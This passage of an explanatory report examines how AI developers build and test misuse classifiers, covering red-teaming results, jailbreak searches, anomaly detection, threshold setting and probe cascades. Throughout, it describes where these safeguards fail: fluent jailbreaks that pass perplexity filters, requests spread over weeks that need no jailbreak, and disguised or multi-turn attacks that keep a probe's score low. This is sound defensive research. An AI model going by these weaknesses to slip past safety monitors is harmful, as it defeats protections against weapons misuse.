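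Recorded attacks go out of date too. Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier caught most of the attacks designed against earlier versions, but people could still find new ones that it missed. Old attacks can show that a developer has fixed known weaknesses and hasn't reintroduced them. The developer needs people to attack the current classifier again to find out how it would fare against someone who adapts to it. Cunningham and colleagues reached the same conclusion and recommend regular human red teaming alongside automated tests.

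### The search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The company tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to see whether the jailbroken model could still do them.

With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak did hardly any damage to the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks in the first round of testing and on 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. That is a good result against this attack, but OpenAI had used the attack to guide its fixes, so the 0% is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would block attacks that the search hadn't found.

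Human testers found more weaknesses. Four private organisations tested the safeguards from early June, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested the system over several rounds, and OpenAI made improvements in response. In every round reported at launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and did not appear to reduce the model's abilities.

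OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. A very large automated search did not find all the jailbreaks that skilled people could. These results concern cybersecurity, where safeguards have to allow much legitimate work that closely resembles an attack, so the results don't show that the biology safeguards would fail as quickly.

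AISI also had information that an ordinary attacker would lack. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that judged the answers, and it saw the classifiers' labels in real time. An attack that took AISI hours might take weeks without that information, or might never succeed. OpenAI hasn't published a test that would show which.

### Whether red teamers resemble attackers

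Red teamers are paid to work on assigned questions, unlike someone planning mass harm. There is good evidence that this affects what red teamers produce. In Anthropic's first programme, the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. They earned money for getting long answers that touched on many of the listed points but would have been useless to someone trying to build a weapon, because the answers lacked the details or context needed to act on them.

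The choice of questions also mattered a great deal. More than 30 reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four did for the hardest. Anthropic chose questions that were safe to show to hundreds of outsiders, which presumably ruled out some of the most dangerous ones. Participants earned their payment once an answer had half as much detail as an unguarded model's, so they had no reason to look for stronger attacks. Anthropic later added a bonus for answers that reached 75%.

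Red teamers have an easier task than real attackers. Sharma and colleagues described the system's design to participants, told most of them which of their answers had passed, and let them try again. A real attacker without scientific training might not know whether an answer was correct. Real attackers also risk losing their accounts, whereas participants in a bug bounty can fail thousands of times without penalty. If well-informed people with this much feedback struggle to get past a classifier, most attackers of similar skill should find it harder still.

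This reply is convincing about how hard it is to get past a classifier, at least for attackers no more skilled than the red teamers, but much less convincing about what attackers would ask. Someone with a real project might spread dual-use questions over several weeks and never need a jailbreak, and a contest with eight or ten fixed questions will produce few examples of that. A classifier trained on red-team data can therefore become much better at recognizing disguised requests and still be poorly prepared for requests that don't need a disguise.

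Developers can narrow the gap by giving red teamers a goal and letting them work out what to ask. OpenAI's six biological tasks seem closer to this than a fixed list of questions, and experts can judge whether the answers would have helped the project. Each exercise takes far more expert time than grading answers to set questions, so a company can probably run only a few.

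## Flagging unusual requests with anomaly detection

Anomaly detection doesn't require the harmful examples that traffic searches, synthetic data and red teaming are meant to supply. A detector is trained only on normal requests, which a company has in enormous numbers, and flags requests that differ too much from them. In principle, it could catch a kind of attack that nobody had thought of. Researchers often call this out-of-distribution detection, because the detector looks for inputs unlike its training data. The approach assumes that harmful requests are unusual, but many resemble normal ones.

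### How to measure what is unusual

A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the normal examples and flags anything outside it. The developer decides roughly what share of normal examples may fall outside, which sets the expected false positive rate.

Other detectors measure how far a request's embedding is from normal ones. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) did this for neural networks with the Mahalanobis distance:

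D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the embedding of the new input and μ is the average embedding of the normal examples. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

Suppose an embedding had only two features, how long a request is and how technical it is, each measured in standard deviations from the average. If long requests are usually technical, with a correlation of 0.9, the formula becomes:

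D² = (length² − 1.8 × length × technicality + technicality²) / 0.19

A request that is two standard deviations longer and two standard deviations more technical than average has a distance of 2.1. One that is just as long but two standard deviations less technical than average has a distance of 8.9. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the detector scores the second as much more unusual because long requests are usually technical.

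A single average describes mixed traffic poorly because the midpoint between poems, code and chemistry questions resembles none of them. Developers can instead fit several clusters or use nearest neighbours, which measures the distance from a new request to the most similar normal ones. A chemistry question then counts as unusual only if it differs from the other chemistry questions.

Text-likelihood detectors use a language model's predictions. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicted each successive token. If the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the tokens is one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish has a very high perplexity, and a common phrase has a low one.

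Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors on a large, assorted collection of unusual data as well as normal data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the general objective, which in simplified form is:

training loss = loss on normal data + λ × loss on outliers

The weight λ determines how much the outliers affect training. When the model is a classifier, it learns to label normal examples correctly but to spread its confidence evenly over all the labels for outliers, so low confidence suggests an anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues report that this training helped detectors recognise kinds of anomaly that were missing from the training data.

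The choice of outliers still matters a lot. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on images. A classifier was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. For a weapons classifier, the easiest outliers to collect are strange but harmless texts, and training on those would teach the detector to flag strange but harmless requests.

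Detectors can also look for unusual internal activations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how a model's activations change from each layer to the next with how they typically change on clean prompts. This might catch a request with ordinary wording that the model processes in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many combinations of features and scoring rules for this kind of detector. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They suggest that the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses but probably needs to improve before high-stakes use.

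### Whether harmful requests look unusual

A dangerous question can be short, polite and grammatical, and use the same terms as a microbiology course. Its embedding may then lie among those of thousands of ordinary science questions.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) tested two standard detectors trained only on safe text. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example as more unusual than a random safe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

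| Test set | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| HatEval (hate speech on Twitter) | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 0.73 | 0.80 |

On the first two sets, both detectors did worse than guessing. Mahalanobis distance ranked a harmful request as more normal than a safe one over 70% of the time, probably because many of the harmful requests are short, plain instructions, like most of the safe data. The detectors did better on hate speech and insults, but those examples were social media posts, which differ from instructions to a chatbot whether or not they are hateful.

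*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) had already found that Mahalanobis distance works well on inputs very different from the normal data but often fails on inputs that resemble it. The paper proposed a relative distance that discounts the ways inputs generally vary. In Ganguly and colleagues' tests, an adapted version of this method scored 0.36 on AdvBench and 0.39 on MaliciousInstruct, still worse than guessing.

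Perplexity has the same weakness. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), a perplexity filter caught every attack prompt that contained machine-optimised gibberish. The researchers had set its threshold at the highest perplexity among the plainly worded requests in AdvBench, so it let all of those through. An audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), tried several perplexity thresholds on 3,000 fluently worded prompts and flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

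Plenty of harmless text is also unusual. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause many false alarms. A perplexity filter on an AI company's traffic would wrongly flag requests from a lot of programmers.

Li and colleagues explain why a better model of normal data doesn't solve this. Judging whether a request is harmful requires comparing how common such requests are among harmful requests with how common they are among normal ones. An anomaly detector estimates only how common they are among normal ones. In the paper's one-dimensional example, normal values centre on 0 and anomalous values on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Values of 2 and −2 are equally unusual for the normal group, but 2 is about seven times as common in the anomalous group as in the normal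 one, while −2 is about 400 times rarer. A detector that uses only the distance from normal data has to treat them alike. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what harmful requests look like, which the developer lacks.

### The most unusual 0.1% of a billion requests

Even if harmful requests tend to look unusual, the tendency has to be very strong to be useful. Suppose a company receives a billion requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and flags the most unusual 0.1%, or one million. The table shows how many harmful requests it catches if they are 1, 10 or 100 times as likely as the average request to be flagged.

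| How much likelier | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 time (no difference) | 1 | 999 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 times | 10 | 990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 times | 100 | 900 | 1 in 10,000 |

A detector that flags harmful requests at 100 times the rate of harmless ones is impressive, but it still misses 90% of the harmful requests. One person would need about 40 years to review the million flags at five minutes each. A random sample of 1,000 flags would contain an average of 0.1 harmful requests. The classifier with 95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate finds 950 harmful requests with half as many flags.

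The highest possible figure is 1,000 times, which would mean every harmful request was flagged. Even then, only one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

### Tests on unseen harms and jailbreaks

When harmful requests are rare, this multiple is approximately recall divided by the false positive rate, so published results give a rough idea of how large it is in practice.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on the internal activations of six language models. The detectors learned from about 206,000 safe examples per model. The test included hateful language, requests for harmful content, and jailbreaks produced by eight attack methods. Their own methods used features from a sparse autoencoder to group the safe examples into clusters, then measured how poorly a new example fitted its nearest cluster.

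At a 5% false positive rate, the best detector for each model caught between 36% and 73% of the harmful examples. A probe trained on labelled harm caught 88% to 96%. The detectors were about 7 to 15 times as likely to flag a harmful example as a harmless one, although this ratio could be higher or lower at a stricter threshold. With a 5% false positive rate, a billion requests would produce about 50 million false alarms.

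These detectors also had an advantage over one that uses requests alone, because they used activations from the end of the model's answer. Models often refuse harmful requests, and refusals are unusual among ordinary answers, so the detectors may partly have been flagging refusals. If so, they would do worst when a jailbreak succeeds, because the model doesn't refuse.

When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the training data, the AUROC of one of their detectors fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. But the harmful labels came from the same data as the test examples, so the adjusted result doesn't show how the detector would handle a new threat. The adjustment also removes the method's main advantage, which was that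 it needed no harmful examples.

The main method in *Trust The Typical* learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and describes each new prompt by its position among its neighbours in three embeddings. The paper reports false positive rates at 95% recall, but the values match whole numbers of harmful prompts, such as 2 of 46 and 133 of 600. They are therefore probably the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones, a common convention in this field. If so, two versions of the method caught 83–84% of AdvBench, 33–42% of HarmBench and 32–41% of MaliciousInstruct, but only 12–19% of XSTest.

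The method did much better on 46 jailbreaks disguised as students' questions, catching 44 of them. But the safe prompts came from Dolly, a general collection of instructions, so the detector may have responded to the style of the 46 questions rather than their danger. A fairer test would compare them with questions from real chemistry students.

Two of the method's four measurements also depend on the other prompts in the test batch. Harmful prompts in a benchmark are close to other harmful prompts, which can make the whole group stand out from the safe data. In real traffic, a harmful request would probably be the only harmful one in its batch. Without those two measurements, the error rate on four benchmarks rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%.

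In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked whether anomaly scores can help an ordinary safety classifier. They trained classifiers on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of the training data. Only one of these, jailbreaks, closely matches the threat from users. The others, such as flattery and insecure code, concern a model's own misbehaviour.

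At a 1% false positive rate, the main classifier caught 90.8% of familiar harms but an average of only 31.3% across the seven unfamiliar kinds. Adding Mahalanobis and perplexity scores raised that average to 39.2% and recall on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 70.0%. Across six underlying models, the gain on jailbreaks ranged from 2 to 26 percentage points. Recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 0.6%.

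The average gain shrank when the team allowed fewer false alarms. At a 0.5% false positive rate, adding anomaly scores raised average recall across familiar and unfamiliar harms by only one or two percentage points. Anthropic's January 2026 system refused 0.05% of traffic, so the benefit at a realistic threshold could be very small.

### What the test sets hide

Many jailbreak detection studies use equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), whose detector also learns from labelled malicious examples, used 500 of each for every type of attack. If a detector catches 95% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones, 95% of its flags would be correct on a balanced test. If only one request in a million were harmful, about one flag in 53,000 would be correct.

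Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in the test set, but a small test set gives too rough an estimate of the false positive rate. A detector that raises no false alarms on 500 harmless prompts could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or six million false alarms in a billion requests.

A detector's test results also depend on which harmless prompts are in the test. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects jailbreaks from the way a model's uncertainty changes between layers. Harmful prompts were harder to separate from harmless ones when the harmless prompts were on sensitive topics instead of routine ones. Most of a biology company's traffic would be harmless prompts on sensitive topics, so a test with everyday prompts would overstate how well the detector would work there.

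### A warning light for the classifier

The evidence gives little support for blocking requests because they are unusual. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the detector's training data. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. A company that blocked unusual requests would shut out speakers of less common languages while letting through plainly worded dangerous questions in English.

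Using anomaly detection to choose items for human review is more defensible, because a false alarm takes up only the reviewer's time. But as the worked example shows, reviewers would find few dangerous requests in general traffic. They are more likely to find them in a small pool that is already suspicious, such as the conversations of an account under investigation.

The best-supported use of anomaly detection is to warn that an input is unlike a classifier's training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this by measuring an input's distance from both the safe and the unsafe examples its classifier was trained on. If the input is far from both, the classifier's label, whether safe or unsafe, is based on little relevant training data.

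Seen this way, the Swahili result is a success. The conversations were harmless, but the detector correctly indicated that the classifier's safety training included no Swahili. The classifier raised no false alarms on these conversations, but it might also have missed harmful requests in Swahili, which the benchmark didn't include. A developer who got this warning could test the classifier on both harmful and harmless Swahili requests and retrain it if necessary. Just 20 harmless Swahili examples cut the detector's own false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall on the harmful test sets.

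A company can also use these warnings without acting on individual requests. If the share of unusual traffic doubles in a week, staff can read a sample to find out whether the cause is a new language, a new product or a jailbreak that has spread online. One careful attacker would not noticeably change that share. If the attacker's questions resemble ordinary science, the detector will not flag them, even if the classifier has never learned to recognise the danger.

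## Training on unbalanced data and setting thresholds

When only one request in a million is harmful, training on the proportions found in real traffic would reward a classifier for calling everything harmless. Developers therefore train on a much more balanced mixture of harmful and harmless examples, gathered from traffic, language models and red teams. This makes the classifier's scores far too high as estimates of the probability that a real request is harmful, so developers have to allow for it when they interpret the scores and choose a threshold.

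### Resampling and class weights

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful examples and a million harmless ones. It can give the two classes equal influence in several ways:

- Undersampling keeps only 1,000 of the harmless examples. Training is quick, but the developer throws away 99.9% of its harmless data.
- Oversampling shows the classifier each harmful example 1,000 times. This keeps all the data, but the classifier may memorise the repeated examples. When Peng and colleagues tested repeated copies of a few jailbreaks, they worked much less well than newly written variants.
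- Class weights multiply the penalty for an error on a harmful example by 1,000. On average this has the same effect as repeating the example, without the extra training time.

Undersampling loses a smaller share of the information than of the data. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) studied 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were of pairs at war. They found that keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs had only a minor effect on the conclusions. Most peaceful pairs, such as Burkina Faso and Saint Lucia, have so little to do with each other that they add almost no information about the causes of war.

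A developer that deletes harmless examples at random will lose most of its hard negatives. It makes more sense to keep the hard negatives and delete the easy examples, although this makes the classifier's scores harder to interpret.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, argued that balancing the classes has little effect on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He recommended training on the data as they are and adjusting the decision afterwards. But he noted that when one class is very common, a standard decision-tree method often simplifies the tree until it puts everything in that class. His analysis doesn't cover neural networks, which could easily fail in a similar way when only one example in a million is harmful.

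### Correcting for the real base rate

A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests might give some requests a score of 99%. About 99 of every 100 requests with that score would be harmful in the balanced training data, but almost none would be in real traffic.

The correction is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a request is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. By Bayes' theorem, these odds are the product of two things: the odds for a random request, and how much more common such a request is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. Moving from training data to real traffic should change only the odds for a random request. In natural logarithms, the correction is:

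corrected log-odds = classifier's log-odds + log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the real base rate and q is the share of training examples that were harmful. If q is 50%, the last term is zero. If p is also one in a million, the middle term is about −13.8, so the developer subtracts about 13.8 from every score.

| Score after balanced training | Log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Corrected probability |
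|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.0 | −13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 99% | 4.6 | −9.2 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | −4.6 | about 1 in 100 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 0.0 | 1 in 2 |

Medical researchers use the same correction because they often develop tests on groups with a much larger share of sick people than the general population. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a multiplication of odds. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) gives a version for any number of categories, which would suit a classifier that separates biological, chemical and nuclear requests.

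Subtracting 13.8 from every score does not change the ranking of requests. If the developer flags the top 0.05%, it flags the same requests with or without the correction, so recall stays the same. The correction helps when someone needs to know what a score means, for example to decide whether it justifies suspending an account.

It also depends on the strong assumption that harmful requests in training look like those in use, and likewise for harmless ones. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls a change in the base rate alone "prior probability shift", which Bayes' theorem can correct. It warns that changes in the relationship between examples and their labels are generally hard to adapt to. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the assumption is especially doubtful for rare classes. A heavily retrained model has few examples of a rare class to learn from, and may group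 them tightly together while new examples of the class remain widely scattered.

King and Zeng illustrate the danger with a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients have sought medical care as well as having cancer, so researchers could mistake a habit of seeing doctors for a sign of cancer.

A classifier trained on synthetic harmful requests and real harmless ones has the same problem. If 90% of the synthetic requests are in complete sentences, compared with 30% of the real ones, the classifier will treat complete sentences as tripling the odds of harm and fragments as dividing them by seven. If real attackers write like everyone else, it will underestimate the odds that their fragments are harmful by a factor of seven. Subtracting 13.8 from every score doesn't fix this, because the requests stay in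 the same wrong order.

Hard negatives can break the assumption too. Elkan notes that a developer who changes the number of harmless examples must keep the mix of examples the same. A training set full of hard negatives makes harmless technical questions look more common than they are, so the corrected probabilities for technical questions will be too low. The real base rate is also uncertain. If the developer assumes one in a million and the real rate is one in ten million, almost every corrected probability will be ten times too high.

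### Setting a threshold with a false-positive budget

A developer can avoid relying on these probabilities by deciding what share of ordinary requests it is willing to flag by mistake and setting the threshold to match. This requires no harmful examples. If the developer will accept false alarms on 0.05% of ordinary requests, it can score a million of them and put the threshold just below the 500th highest score. One or two harmful requests in the sample would make almost no difference to the threshold.

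The sample needs to be large. With only 10,000 requests, the threshold would depend on the five highest scores, and the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.1%. With a million requests, the true rate would probably be within a tenth of the target.

Developers need harmful examples only to find out how much recall the budget buys, or to choose between systems that meet it. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues had two thresholds to set, one for the input classifier and one for the output classifier. They tried many combinations and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting all of these limits:

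| Test data | Limit on false positives |
|---|---:|
| Longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations | 0.5% more than without classifiers |
| Single requests from WildChat | 5% in total |
| OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful | 5% more than without classifiers |

The limit for OR-Bench can be looser because people rarely send requests like the ones in it. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, the chosen thresholds raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals.

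Even with an overall limit on false positives, most of them can affect a small group of users. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, the same classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model would have answered, about nine times the increase in refusals for general traffic. A company could set a separate limit for chemistry, but raising the threshold for chemistry questions would weaken the classifier where chemical weapons requests are most likely to appear.

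### What the costs of errors imply

A budget doesn't explain how many false alarms a company ought to accept. Decision theory offers an answer. If correct decisions cost nothing, the company should flag a request when its probability of being harmful is above:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs $1 in lost time and irritation, and a miss costs $10,000, the company should flag any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A score of about 99% corresponds to that chance after the base-rate correction. Flagging such requests makes sense even though nearly all of them are harmless. Elkan makes a similar point about banks, which can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

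The formula gives an absurdly low threshold if a company uses the full cost of a catastrophe as the cost of a miss. At $100 billion, the threshold would be one in 100 billion. If one request in a million is harmful, a random request would be 100,000 times above that threshold. The system would block nearly everything, because it would allow only requests scored as at least 100,000 times less likely to be harmful than average. More generally, at this rate of harmful requests, blocking all requests is cheaper than blocking none if a miss costs more than about a million false alarms.

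Not every harmful request that gets an answer should be counted as a catastrophe, because most people who send one could not or would not carry out an attack, and some could get the information elsewhere. Nobody has good enough data to say whether one missed request in a million or one in 10,000 would lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and the threshold depends on the answer. If such an attack cost $100 billion, the first rate would make the average miss cost $100,000 and put the threshold at about one in 100,000. The second would make the average miss cost $10 million, and the threshold would again be below the base rate.

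The harm from false alarms is also hard to estimate because it varies by request. Blocking one student's question about viruses is a nuisance, but blocking every biologist's questions could delay medical research. A company that sets a false-positive budget doesn't have to estimate the harm of a catastrophe explicitly, but its budget still implies an estimate. In the worked example at the start, the classifier raised about 526 false alarms for each harmful request it caught, so a company that accepts this is acting as if catching one harmful request is worth at least that many false alarms.

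Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 5 on the share of attacks missed, 50 on the share of ordinary requests flagged, and 2 on the share of hard negatives flagged.

These weights make the false alarm rate count ten times as much as the miss rate, but the weight of each individual error depends on how common attacks are. If one request in a million were an attack, a million requests would contain 999,999 chances for a false alarm and one for a miss, so one miss would count as much as about 100,000 false alarms. Requests for help with cyberattacks are probably more common than that, which would make the ratio smaller.

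The team had first given missed attacks a weight of 1 but found that the probes missed far too many. With a weight of 5, the probe the team later selected missed 8.6% of short attacks, down from 16.7%, but flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, up from 0.21%.

### How the probe works

Anthropic's January 2026 system, which held up better under red teaming than its predecessors, starts with a linear probe. The probe takes the activations from every layer of the protected model, multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

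The probe has to classify an answer while the model is still writing it, because a late flag is of little use. The January 2025 system blocked about 97% of 10,000 recorded jailbreak answers, but in 117 cases the part the user would already have seen was harmful.

A probe that judges unfinished answers is hard to train because each training label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same introduction to laboratory safety, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the harmless introduction at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this problem and with false alarms.

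The first change was to smooth the probe's score during training by averaging it over the latest 16 tokens, so one odd word can't trigger a flag by itself. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The second change was a weighted loss, the loss being the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The weight of each position in the answer is:

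weight = exp(smoothed score) / sum of exp(smoothed score) over all positions

Suppose an answer has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 2 at three positions. Their weights are about 0.2%, 0.2% and 99.5%, so training depends almost entirely on the position with the highest score. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for giving a low score to the harmless introduction of a harmful answer, but a large one for a single high score in a harmless answer. The large penalty is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop the answer.

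The team tested the changes on its set of recorded red-team attacks. Each change reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. Using every layer also lowered the share, to about 1.4%. The probe did better than the smallest separate classifier and almost as well as one trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block anything alone.

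### From the probe to a final decision

The probe monitors every exchange and passes on any whose score goes above a low threshold. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, both expressed as log-odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. The exchange is rated slightly more likely harmless than harmful, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one.

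Anthropic tried the system in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score live traffic without acting on it. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or 500 exchanges in a million. If about one exchange in a million were dangerous, nearly all of those 500 flags would be false alarms.

The main improvement was in cost:

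| System | Computing cost relative to the oldest system | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| January 2026 system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The January 2026 system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and one-eighth as much as the earlier cascade. The earlier cascade's first stage used about 77% of its compute and passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Replacing the first stage with a probe that needs almost no compute leaves 23%, and passing on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% cuts that to about 13%, or one-eighth. The new system flags slightly more traffic than the earlier cascade, though the figures come from different periods.

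### Misses in a cascade

The second classifier scores only the exchanges that the probe passes on, so even a perfect second classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses. If the probe passes on 98% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier flags 95% of those, overall recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Of 1,000 harmful exchanges, the probe misses 20 and the second classifier misses another 49.

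The first threshold should be low because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing, while a harmful exchange that the first stage never flags isn't passed on for further checks. The probe keeps checking as the model writes, so an exchange that starts out looking harmless can still cross the threshold later. But a disguise that keeps the probe's score low throughout the exchange gets past the whole system.

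Combining two detectors can increase recall if both read every exchange and either can flag it. Suppose each misses 5% of harmful exchanges. Together they will miss only 0.25% if their misses are independent, but still 5% if they miss the same exchanges, in which case the second detector adds only computation and perhaps more false alarms. Averaging their scores has the same limitation, because the second detector can correct the first only if it gives the missed exchanges higher scores.

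Cunningham and colleagues looked for such differences using Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two detectors rank the same exchanges from most to least suspicious. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was lower between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone, while combining two separate classifiers helped only modestly.

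This is good evidence that the probe adds something, but it may overstate how much. Anthropic's earlier red teamers attacked systems guarded by separate classifiers. If the recorded attacks came from that red teaming, many would have been designed to get past separate classifiers and few to get past a probe. The two detectors also learned from the same synthetic exchanges, and the probe's training labels came from another classifier, so both detectors may miss a threat that the constitution left out.

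### Longer conversations and other shifts

The probe analysis at Anthropic used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how well a probe works on much longer ones. Kramár and colleagues tested this with prompts of up to about a million tokens, which they made by surrounding short requests with code. The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a classifier. Except where noted, they trained the probes only on short prompts and a few longer conversations.

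| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
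| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up about 0.01% of the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but the harmful tokens still had too little influence on the score. The rolling-window version calculates a weighted average for each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest, so harmless code elsewhere in the prompt doesn't lower the score.

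Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. Neither approach reliably caught multi-turn attacks or attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than 40% of the rewritten ones. The team had only 41 multi-turn attacks to train on, so more examples might help. The team concluded that its methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

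These figures also come from a fairly loose threshold, and the rolling-window probe would miss more attacks at a stricter one. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, 14 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged. This comparison is rough because the two companies tested different subjects and traffic.

Google's team also got its best results by combining a probe with a language model. In its cascade, the probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic's system runs a second check before it flags anything, which should prevent some false alarms. Neither design rechecks a prompt if the probe gives it a low enough score.

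Taking the highest score in a prompt makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they have more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each separate stretch of ten tokens had a one in 100,000 chance of doing so, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of producing at least one accidental high score. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 1.1% of short harmless coding requests but 82% of very long ones. They had chosen its threshold using short prompts, where the problem did not appear.

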